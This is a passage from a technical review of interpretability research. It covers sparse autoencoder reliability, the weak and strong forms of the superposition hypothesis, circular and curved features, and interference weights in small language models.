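The figures vary widely with the type and size of the dictionary. Leask's team found matches for 94 percent of latents in a small GPT-2 dictionary with 3,072 entries, although they compared only the writing directions. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement among smaller dictionaries than among larger ones, and more among dictionaries trained with a penalty than among TopK dictionaries. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

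In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which latents are unreliable. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The unstable latents mattered less, since removing them raised the model's loss only slightly, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. They were also more likely to respond to word fragments or punctuation. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at around 8 percent.

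The unstable latents of different runs lay in a similar part of the activation space, which suggests that each run divides the same region differently. An artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions shows how this can happen. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in almost every run, but a latent in the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing. In GPT-2, though, the unstable latents spanned about 60 percent of the layer's dimensions by one measure, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones, so overlap between runs is less surprising than in the artificial example.

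Gerasimov and colleagues largely fixed the problem by pooling the latents of several runs, keeping those most likely to reappear, and briefly training the resulting dictionary. This dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The older penalty-based type had hardly any unstable latents, but it explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK at similar sparsity.

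Stability across runs also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which automated descriptions had failed to do. A large share of the latents in dictionaries for the trained GPT-2 were stable, compared with a much smaller share for a randomly initialised copy. A latent's reappearance across runs is therefore better evidence that it came from the network's training than a convincing description is. It doesn't show that the network uses the latent, since a pattern in the data would also reappear in every run.

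### What dictionaries leave out

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance, so up to 35 percent remained unexplained. A larger dictionary helps, but perhaps not without limit. For a layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels's team fitted the unexplained share with the formula

0.186 + 2.708/N^0.317,

where N is the number of latents. This gives about 31 percent for 16,000 latents and 22 percent for a million, and it never falls below 18.6 percent. The limit is an extrapolation, and its cause is unclear. The remainder may contain rare features, structure that isn't sparse, or curved features that single directions fit badly.

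The share of variance that a dictionary misses doesn't show how much the missing part affects the model's output. In a 2024 experiment by Braun and others, an ordinary autoencoder had 593 latents clustered around one direction along which activations varied strongly. Changing the activation along that direction had almost no effect on the output, except at the first token. Gurnee and others reported the reverse in 2026. They used the model's sensitivity to small changes to find a component that made up only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of certain concept vectors. When they swapped this component for another concept's, that concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest of the vector.

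In some cases the unexplained part clearly matters. When Marks's team traced how a small model makes verbs agree with their subjects, removing the parts of the residual stream that the dictionaries failed to rebuild severely disrupted the model. Transcoders also leave a part unexplained. In an 18-layer model, the best set of transcoders, with 10 million latents in total, left 39 percent of the weighted paths from input to output passing through unexplained errors. Researchers usually add these errors back so that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on the text they are studying, so this match doesn't show that the latents explain the output.

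### Comparisons with simple probes

Dictionaries with imperfect latents could still be useful, for example to detect a concept in a model's activations. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) builds a detector by picking the latents whose average values differ most between examples with and without the concept, then training a linear classifier on them. The simplest alternative is to train a linear probe directly on the activations.

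*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared dictionaries with simple probes under four conditions in which a dictionary might help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. According to Shi and colleagues, the simple probes did better on average in all four, although dictionaries did better on some datasets. They also describe AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu's team, in which dictionary methods were not competitive with simpler methods at detecting concepts or steering a model's output.

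The gap also appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a model of neutrino detections scored 0.925 at predicting whether the reconstructed direction would be inaccurate, but that no single latent passed the tests for this property. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives a reason not to read these results as evidence against superposition. Autoencoders also did worse than linear probes on its artificial data, which were built with superposition and have 16,384 known features, each with a direction, in 768 dimensions. The probes detected when the 4,096 most frequent features were active with an average score of 0.974 out of 1, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88.

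The comparison also favours probes in one respect, because a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of, whereas a dictionary can suggest concepts nobody was looking for. Dictionaries can also give shorter explanations than neurons do. In the study of verb agreement, about 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

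### Which failures the weights could repair

No study appears to have tested which of these failures researchers could fix using the network's weights. But the failures have different causes, and the weights clearly contain information relevant to some of them.

Absorption is one such case. The absorbing dictionary mixes the animal direction into the elephant direction, so a neuron that reads only the animal direction has a virtual weight from both the animal and elephant latents. If most neurons in the next layer have simpler connections to the separate directions, their weights are evidence for the dictionary without absorption.

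The same idea could help with splitting. If ten latents have nearly the same virtual weights to everything that follows, they probably function as one feature in the network. Where runs divide a plane differently, the weights might show which of its directions affect later layers.

Here too, gradients can take the place of weight analysis. Braun and others trained a second version of the autoencoder that had used 593 latents for a nearly useless direction. They trained this one to preserve the model's output and later activations as well, and it used only two latents for that direction. The training ran the later layers and used their gradients, but it did not require analysing their weights. When they trained autoencoders to preserve only the output, however, the latents differed from run to run.

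The weights help less when a dictionary fails because of its training. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data with no later layers, and TopK recovered nearly all the equally frequent features from activations alone. The other types of sparse autoencoder therefore failed because of their training, not because the activations lacked information. Dead latents are also a training problem, as the GPT-4 dictionary shows.

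Of these failures, missing rare features is the strongest argument for studying the weights. A feature that is active once in a hundred million tokens will probably not appear in a recording of ten million, but the weights that compute it are always in the network. Someone who could read those weights might find the feature without waiting for it to occur. Methods that use recorded inputs to decide which parts of the weights matter would still miss the feature unless it occurs in those inputs.

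## Which findings would count against superposition

Polysemantic neurons, interpretable latents and dictionaries much larger than the layer all fit the superposition hypothesis, but each can also occur without superposition. Findings that the hypothesis rules out would be more decisive, and which findings those are depends on how strongly the hypothesis is stated.

### A weak form and a strong form

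According to the weak form of the hypothesis, in some layers a trained network uses more features than the layer has dimensions. According to the strong form, every activation is a sum of a few such features, each with one fixed direction, plus noise. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) paraphrase the original hypothesis in roughly this strong form in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In the same year Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised a "strong feature hypothesis", which adds that every feature has a single meaning people can understand.

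A single structure that the network uses but that isn't a sparse sum would refute the strong form of the hypothesis. For example, if 5,000 features share 990 dimensions of a layer and the network uses the other ten to represent a curve, the strong form is false, though the weak form is still true. Finding one layer without superposition would not refute the weak form, which concerns only some layers.

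### Predictions that could fail

| Finding | What it would count against | Origin of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of the features a layer uses is no longer than the layer is wide | the weak form, for that layer | follows from the definition |
| The same features overlap just as much in a wider layer | a shortage of dimensions as the cause of the overlap | follows from the shortage explanation |
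| Rarely paired features with overlapping directions occur together without the expected errors | the weak form, for those features | follows from the definition of interference |
| Ever wider dictionaries never settle on a fixed set of latents | the strong form | Smith |
| The network uses a structure that separate directions describe badly | the strong form | Smith |

A list of 800 features for a layer with 1,000 dimensions would count against superposition only if it were complete. Replacing each activation with the sum of its listed features would have to leave the network's output unchanged, even on rare inputs. Showing that the network uses only 800 dimensions would not be enough, because those dimensions could contain thousands of overlapping features.

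Activating many features at once would help to show whether they are in superposition. If 10,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 0.03. With 500 features active at strength 1, interference typically changes each reading by about 0.7, compared with a signal of 1. Perpendicular directions would cause no interference. So if hundreds of features chosen at random keep their separate effects when active together, they are probably not in superposition. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because such unusual activations might disrupt the network for other reasons.

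Counting the functions a network computes has already overturned one apparent example of superposition. The small network with 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 functions, but without the leak through its direct path it did no better than a network that computes 50 and ignores the rest. Counts are less conclusive in language models because some features are rare. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah noted that a dictionary had latents for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, while the model also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections. He inferred that there might be at least a hundred times as many features, many of them perhaps too rare to find. A defender of superposition could therefore attribute any low count to rare features that the search missed.

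If features overlap because the layer is too narrow, the overlap should shrink in a wider layer. The comparison has to track the same features across widths, because a wider layer may also represent features that a narrower one dropped. Prieto and colleagues varied the width of small networks with 12 features whose correlations form a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the features' directions formed a circle. With six to ten they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 they were perpendicular. In networks trained on word occurrences, the directions for months became nearly perpendicular at a width where those for Roman numerals still overlapped.

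However, a penalty on large weights can preserve the overlap, because sharing directions lets the layer represent correlated features with smaller weights. In the same experiments, clusters of related words faded as the layer grew but reappeared when training included such a penalty. Overlap that persists in a wide layer is therefore evidence against a shortage of dimensions as the cause, but the features may still meet both conditions for superposition.

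Superposition also predicts errors when features with overlapping directions are active together. If two features rarely occur together and their directions have a dot product of −0.3, each reading should fall from 1 to 0.7 when both are active at strength 1. An equally rare pair with perpendicular directions should show no such error. Stevinson and colleagues found similar evidence in small networks, where their attacks worked by exploiting overlap. In a large layer most overlaps are tiny, so only pairs with unusually large overlap would give a clear result, and later layers might correct the error.

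For features that usually occur together, errors should instead appear when one of them occurs alone. Prieto and colleagues found this for the word "Beatles". In 81 percent of the test passages containing it, their network recovered the word better in context than on its own.

Smith suggested that if the strong form of the hypothesis is true, a wide enough dictionary should converge on the true features, but knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. TopK autoencoders have since recovered nearly all the features in some artificial data. Dictionaries for language models still differ between runs, and larger ones contain latents that smaller ones lack. This is only weak evidence against the strong form, because it may result from how researchers train the dictionaries.

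### Days and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues searched for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if, after rotating and shifting it, one can split it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together. A circle can't be split like this, because its horizontal and vertical coordinates depend on each other however one rotates it. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a point with a horizontal coordinate of 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0, and a point with a horizontal coordinate of 0 must have a vertical coordinate of 1 or −1.

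Researchers grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, also have circles for days and months, and can often answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. When the researchers moved an early activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average, the answer changed almost as much as when they replaced the entire activation.

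Seven separate features with overlapping directions would not explain why the model represents the days of the week in order. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from Apollo Research, argues that superposition therefore does not fully explain activations. Engels and colleagues dropped the strong form of the hypothesis but kept the weak form, proposing that activations are sparse sums of many features, each of which may have a few dimensions.

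Olah replied for Anthropic that a representation can be linear without each feature being one-dimensional. In his view, it matters more that features add up and that scaling a feature changes only its intensity. He suggested testing whether the days of the week are a single circular feature or several ordinary ones. If the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" lies between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence for a continuous circle.

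Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the activation towards the next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 1.2 minutes. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

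When a prompt expressed doubt between two days of the week, the activation usually stayed near the direction of one of them and moved towards the centre. This looks more like seven one-dimensional features whose strength reflects confidence than like one continuous feature. But days are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

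A network that represents months on a circle may not use that circle to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 percent of cases. A circle of months is present at the position where the model reads "August", but at the position where it calculates the answer, a circle appears only several layers after the addition.

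This is compatible with the earlier intervention by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day or month but didn't show how the model calculates from there. The addition itself uses circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. For example, the number 14 is four tenths of the way round the circle with period 10 and four fifths of the way round the one with period 5. Changing these positions changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the researchers had to make the signal ten times as strong as usual. So the model seems to use features with more than one dimension, but for numbers rather than months.

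### Compressed features or coordinates

A circle of months is compatible with the strong form of the hypothesis, because Prieto and colleagues produced one from features that were one-dimensional by design. Each of the 10,000 features recorded whether a certain word occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and the network compressed them into 1,000 dimensions. January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and the network's month directions formed a circle in calendar order. Weighted sums alone recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

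The researchers contrast features that record whether something is present with features that record a value. To study the second kind, they trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities occurred only once, so there was no pattern in which cities appeared together, but the network still arranged them as on a map. When they kept only the two map coordinates and replaced the rest with averages, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent. Removing only the coordinates lowered it to 22 percent.

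The network uses two numbers per city, so this map is not a compressed list of city features. A wider layer should therefore keep the map, but it should lose a circle that exists only because the layer has too few dimensions. Both coordinates apply to every city, so they are dense within this task. In a language model, they might matter only in texts about places and so could still be sparse overall, which would fit the strong form.

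### Counting characters on a curve

To continue a text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives tokens instead of individual characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. Replacing only the part of an activation in these six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

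The curve can be described sparsely with ten latents. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and about two are active at a time. Together they reconstruct the curve well, though with slight kinks. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* compares such latents to the proverbial blind men, each touching a different part of an elephant.

The curve explains the calculation more simply than the sparse description, whose extra pieces and connections Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". One attention head compares the character count with the line width. Its weights rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and the dot product is greatest when the line is almost full. If count and width were each represented by a single number, the head could only multiply them. With a width of 50, counts of 20, 45 and 70 would give 1,000, 2,250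 and 3,500, with no peak near the end of the line.

Probes misjudge the count by about five characters on average, so they can't recover 150 separate features. This weighs against defending the strong form by treating each count as its own feature, which would put 150 features into six dimensions. Unlike with the seven days, every position along this curve occurs in ordinary text, so the curve isn't just a line drawn through a few points. Gurnee and colleagues add that these six dimensions are active on most inputs, which makes them less suitable for superposition. The result is good evidence against the strong form but doesn't affect the weak form, since thousands of other features could still share the remaining dimensions.

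Sentence structure is a different problem, because adding features together doesn't record how they relate. If the activation for a sentence were just the sum of "dog", "man" and "bites", then "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have the same activation. The network could have further features, such as "dog as the one that bites", but a list of these would miss any general rule that connects them. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) treats how networks represent structured data as an open question.

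### The case against the strong feature hypothesis

Smith criticizes the idea that a large enough catalogue of understandable features would completely describe a network. But Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions and considers superposition relatively uncontroversial.

Some directions may have a function without an obvious meaning. For example, a network could use one to count the steps of an internal procedure, and nobody would recognise this from the texts that activate it. A latent's strongest examples can also be misleading. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, although their strongest examples suggested something more specific.

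A network may also represent something tacitly, without having a feature for it. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes explicit representations from tacit ones. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many continuations favours it, although no single part of the program represents the reason. Some rules must also be tacit, because if applying a rule always required a feature for it, the network would need another rule for using that feature, and so on without end. If Smith is right, a model that can answer questions about a coffee shop need not have a coffee-shop feature, and Olah's estimate of the number of missing features could be too high.

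One reader replied that existing methods can't distinguish a network without linear features from one whose linear features people don't understand. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the feature model would be evidence against the hypothesis, and cited the work of Engels and colleagues as an example. But Smith conceded that someone could still defend the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely.

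Another reader gave a reason to expect networks to represent properties as directions. When a network combines several properties and must decide about one of them, the boundary between the two outcomes has a single perpendicular direction. This makes linear features likely for some tasks, but it doesn't show that everything in a network has this form. Smith later thought the original criticism should have been more confident, but still regarded sparse autoencoders as useful for exploration.

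### Other reasons why neurons look polysemantic

If superposition turned out to be false, polysemantic neurons would need another explanation. Chance patterns in the starting weights and features that don't line up with individual neurons can both produce them, even when a layer has enough neurons for every feature. A neuron can also seem polysemantic because it responds to a single quantity that the observer doesn't recognise. For instance, a neuron for entropy would respond both when a gas warms up and when two gases mix, which might look unrelated.

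Some calculations also create neurons that respond to several things. A network can multiply two numbers by using

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

A layer can multiply two numbers, x and y, by computing ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)². For x = 3 and y = 1, this gives 4 − 1 = 3. ReLU neurons can approximate the squares, and a neuron that helps approximate the first square responds when either number is large. That neuron looks polysemantic even though the layer has to represent only two features.

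The meaning a neuron appears to have is sometimes an illusion. In 2013 Szegedy's team found that single neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that neurons in BERT, an early language model, can appear to represent one simple concept when they represent something much more complicated. The study attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in common datasets. If similar sentences have similar activations, the sentences whose activations lie furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble each other. That resemblance may hold only in one dataset, so the study distinguishes concept directions within a dataset from global ones.

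Controls with random networks show that latents can be easy to describe even when the network hasn't been trained. If random combinations of neurons look as meaningful as single neurons, a direction in a trained network can also look meaningful without the network having learned it. A layer has infinitely many directions, so more of them can look meaningful than the layer has neurons, whether or not superposition is true.

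### Can the hypothesis be refuted without a definition of "feature"?

Suppose ten neurons identify 1,024 people, each represented by a different pattern of 1s and −1s. One can describe the layer as having ten features, one per neuron and all always active, or 1,024 features, one per person. The dot product of the activation with the right person's pattern is 10, and with anyone else's it is at most 8. Subtracting 8 from each dot product, applying ReLU and dividing by 2 gives 1 for the right person and 0 for everyone else.

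The code is dense and has no superposition by the first count, but by the second it contains 1,024 overlapping features that can be recovered perfectly from ten dimensions. As with the colours and shapes, only the way later layers use the code can show which count is right.

Whether a result refutes superposition depends on how "feature" is defined. There is little agreement on a definition, and the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* lists at least three meanings of "linear representation" alone. Olah defends changing definitions as a normal part of research, and the revision after the discovery of circular features was arguably an improvement. But if researchers may redefine features after every unwelcome result, no result can refute the hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable claims.

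Researchers could make the weak form falsifiable by deciding before an experiment which properties count as features, which decoder must recover them and how accurately, and what evidence would show that the network uses them. They would also need a rule for rare features, such as counting only those that occur at least once in a million tokens. A negative result would then refute a specific claim about one layer, even if other definitions remained possible. The strong form is easier to test because one well-understood structure can refute it. The counting curve already does so if features must be one-dimensional, but not if a feature may be a curve.

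A definition can also settle in advance whether interpretation requires weights. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …*, a post about sparse autoencoders, proposes that true features should be a property of the model's weights, recognisable without the full dataset. This definition has a good rationale, since it excludes patterns in the data that the model doesn't use. But anyone who adopts it can't then cite it as evidence that activation-based methods miss something.

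### What failure would mean for weight-based methods

If the weak form failed, the claim that no rotation of a layer gives the right units would lose its main support, and superposition would no longer be a reason to think that weight analysis is necessary. Recordings might still not show which rotation the network uses, as when French and dog values formed a round cloud, so researchers would still need weights, gradients or interventions to find it. The weights would also be easier to analyze, because perpendicular feature directions produce no interference weights.

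If only the strong form fails, researchers can still read the weights, but a single virtual weight no longer describes the connection between two features that each occupy several dimensions. In the line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues passed sets of directions for character counts and line widths through an attention head's weights. The cosine similarity between the two sets was at most about 0.25 before this step, but afterwards it was close to 1 for counts slightly below the line width. The calculation used the weights, but the directions came from probes trained on activations.

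Feucht and colleagues also combined the two kinds of evidence. They identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer, that perform the addition. The neurons fall into groups, and each group's output weights point into the plane of a circle with a particular period.

Smith's argument about tacit knowledge is another reason to start from mechanisms instead of a list of features, which favours methods that divide the weights directly. But the argument also implies a limit to what those methods can find. AlphaZero's search runs its network many times, so even a complete account of the weights would leave out the search.

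## Measuring interference between features in the weights

The case for analysing weights depends on extracting information from them that recorded activations lack. Superposition makes this harder because when features share dimensions, the connections between them share weights. The virtual weight between two features can therefore be large even if that connection serves no purpose in the network.

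### How overlap creates false connections

Suppose a weight matrix W connects two layers that both have features in superposition. Let C be the table of intended connections, where Cᵢⱼ is how strongly feature j of the first layer should affect feature i of the second. Chris Olah suggested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) that W is then roughly a sum with one term for each intended connection:

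W ≈ Σ Cᵢⱼ u′ᵢuⱼᵀ

Here uⱼ is the direction of feature j in the first layer and u′ᵢ is the direction of feature i in the second. Each term takes the dot product of the activation with uⱼ and writes the result along u′ᵢ.

The virtual weight from feature l to feature k comes from reading W along their two directions, which gives u′ₖᵀWuₗ. Inserting the sum for W turns this into

Vₖₗ = Σ (u′ₖ·u′ᵢ) Cᵢⱼ (uⱼ·uₗ).

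The expressions in brackets are overlaps between features of the same layer. If G contains all the dot products between the first layer's directions and G′ those between the second layer's, the whole table of virtual weights is

V = G′CG.

If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, G and G′ are identity matrices, so the virtual weights equal the intended connections. Overlap between directions adds a share of other connections to each virtual weight.

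Take French, dogs and code at 120 degrees to each other in both layers, and suppose the network only has to copy each feature from one layer to the next. C is then the identity matrix, while G and G′ have 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. The virtual weights are:

| | From French | From dogs | From code |
|---|---|---|---|
| To French | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| To dogs | −0.75 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
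| To code | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 |

In this table, the six connections that should not exist appear half as strong as the three real ones, with the opposite sign. A reader would wrongly conclude that the French feature suppresses the dog and code features.

The weight from French to dogs is the sum of −0.5 from the French connection, −0.5 from the dogs connection and 0.25 from the code connection. The code term is positive because it is the product of two overlaps of −0.5. Products of this kind also raise each real connection from 1 to 1.5. Olah had noted that interference between weights can be helpful in this way.

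The network can still copy a single active feature, because a ReLU removes the negative inputs that the false connections give to the other two features.

In larger layers, the false connections are weaker but far more numerous. If 10,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions and the network copies each one, a false connection is typically about 4 percent as strong as a real one, but there are 9,999 false connections for every real one. If the real connections differed in strength, the weak ones would be hard to distinguish from the false ones.

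When features outnumber dimensions, G and G′ have no inverses, so one can't use them to undo the mixing and calculate C. In the example with three features, a second network could have each feature suppress the other two with strength −1 and not support itself. Its weight matrix W would be the same as the copying network's, because the three directions add up to zero. One therefore can't tell from the weights which table of connections is the intended one. One could prefer the copying network because it needs three connections instead of six, but this assumes that the intended connections are sparse.

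Compressed sensing relies on the same kind of assumption. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, considered applying it to weights but warned that W might not be a sum of separate connections. In their example, two features share one dimension in opposite directions, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this, but the formula for W adds a 2 for each feature and gives 4. So G′CG explains how false connections arise, but training may not produce exactly the weights it gives.

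### Interference weights in small networks

Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight's actual value and the value it would have without superposition. Under the second, the whole virtual weight counts as interference if removing it alone doesn't raise the loss. Suppose a virtual weight would be 1 without superposition but is 0.8. The interference is −0.2 under the first definition, but under the second the whole weight counts as real if removing it raises the loss.

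The ideal values are unknown in a trained language model. One might try to find them by expanding the model so that every virtual weight becomes a separate number, and continuing training. But the expanded model could learn connections that the original does not represent, even approximately, or its features could change.

The researchers began with the 2022 toy model, using 100 features and 20 dimensions. They treated it as 100 tiny circuits that each copy one feature. Because the same matrix writes and reads the features, the overlaps enter only once, and the virtual weights are the entries of G. Only 100 of these 10,000 weights correspond to intended connections.

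The researchers compared the toy model's weights with the virtual weights that Bricken and colleagues had calculated between their one-layer language model's latents and its next-token scores. The distribution of weights in the toy model resembled that of a latent for Hebrew text. In both studies, when researchers trained the same network twice from different random starting points, real connections were clearly positive in both runs, but a false connection's strength in one run didn't predict its strength in the other. The similarity is only visual, but it suggests that language models have interference weights too.

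In the simple toy model, one could keep the large weights and ignore the small ones. This would not work for another latent in the language model, which responds to base64 (a way of writing data as text), because its plausible and implausible connections overlapped in strength. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues gave a network a more complicated task with 128 features and 16 dimensions. The features formed eight groups of 16. Each feature had a 10 percent chance of affecting any given feature in its group, with a strength between 0 and 1, so about 200 of the 16,384 virtual weights were intended. Some false connections were stronger than some real ones, so no threshold on strength separated the two.

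The researchers had difficulty finding settings that produced this result and could not get it to persist when they trained the networks to completion. They asked readers to treat the whole note like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting and to have low confidence in its claims.

Another experiment suggests why the strongest false connections may be especially confusing. The researchers divided 200 features into two sets that were never active together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. Training puts little pressure on the model to reduce this interference, because it does no harm. As a result, some of the largest virtual weights can connect unrelated features.

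Testing every virtual weight in a large model takes too much computation, since ten million features form 100 trillion pairs. The researchers tried estimates that need less computation, such as multiplying each virtual weight by the average activation of its source feature when its target is active. These estimates looked much more promising when the test gave more credit for finding the connections that affect the loss most, instead of counting all real connections equally.

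In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) replicated the more complicated network, although they had to keep one of its two weight matrices fixed to reproduce its behaviour reliably. They then trained a ranking of the virtual weights. At each step, their method picks a random number of weights to keep, turns down the rest, and adjusts the ranking to reduce the loss. It separated real from false connections much better than the earlier estimates. Removing the lowest-ranked weights brought the loss below that of the complete network, as one would expect if some of these weights were harmful.

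This shows that researchers can extract the important connections from weights in superposition, at least in a small network whose features they already know.

### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a model trained on real text. Their transformer has one layer, 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. All communication between its parts passes through a residual stream with 256 dimensions. They left out the normalisation steps that most language models have, so that virtual weights would be fixed products of matrices.

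They replaced the layer's neurons with a transcoder with 4,096 latents and calculated a virtual weight for every possible connection. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 text positions, or 5,120 in total. The model has four attention heads.

| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| current input to next-token score | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| current input to latent | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
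| latent to next-token score | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
| attended input to next-token score | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 million |
| attended input to latent | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 million |
| input to input, deciding where each head attends | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 105 million |

There are about 331 million virtual weights in total. Together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, they reproduce the original model's output exactly. But they can't all vary independently, because they come from only 2.9 million numbers.

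The direct connections from tokens to next-token scores are especially good evidence because the meaning of a token is known. Researchers who study latents always have to worry that the dictionary is wrong, but bad latents can't be the cause of any interference found in these connections.

Turner and colleagues found such a case in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

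The model correctly predicts "E" because several paths contribute to each token's score, and "E" is the only token that every path scores fairly highly. Each path gives its highest score to a wrong token: " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and its position, "ely" for the attention path, and "ATION" for the path through the neurons.

The researchers attribute the "utions" weight to superposition, because a large weight here would not help a model that could set each virtual weight separately. Training similar models with wider residual streams would test this explanation.

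### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The study measures each virtual weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the loss. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, meaning that removing it lowers the loss.

For a weight w that affects the score of a single next token, effectiveness is

½ w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

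where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. The formula approximates how far the model's predicted probabilities would move if one removed the weight.

Suppose w is 1, and s is 1 on the source token and 0 on all others. The source token makes up 1 percent of the text. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.2 whenever the source is present, the effectiveness is ½ × 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0008. If the probability is 0.0001, the effectiveness is 1,600 times lower, although the weight is the same. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other paths make its target very unlikely.

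Helpfulness, unlike effectiveness, depends on which token actually comes next. With w = 1 and p = 0.2, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.86 if the target is the next token and lowers it by 0.14 if it isn't. The weight is helpful on average if the target follows the source more than about 13.5 percent of the time. A weight towards a token that never follows the source, such as "utions" after "IN", can only be harmful.

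The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the direct weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" disappeared from the top of the list. "T" came first and "E" second, and "T" follows "IN" even more often than "E" does. Sorting by size is much less informative, because the median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest one, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum.

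Some large virtual weights are helpful, such as those from a latent for Chinese text to the tokens that begin Chinese characters. By contrast, a latent that responds to the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remained among the most effective ones.

Another latent can be understood only by looking at several virtual weights together, because individual weights can be misleading even when they are correct. The latent responds to line breaks in program code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Information about position also reaches the latent through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The weights that most affect its activation include negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention to nearby code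 pushes the latent to activate on all whitespace, and the negative weights stop it from activating on whitespace other than line breaks.

### Why the model stayed dense

To see whether the same pattern holds throughout the model, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, and those at the top were all helpful. In each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

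They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective:

| Share removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

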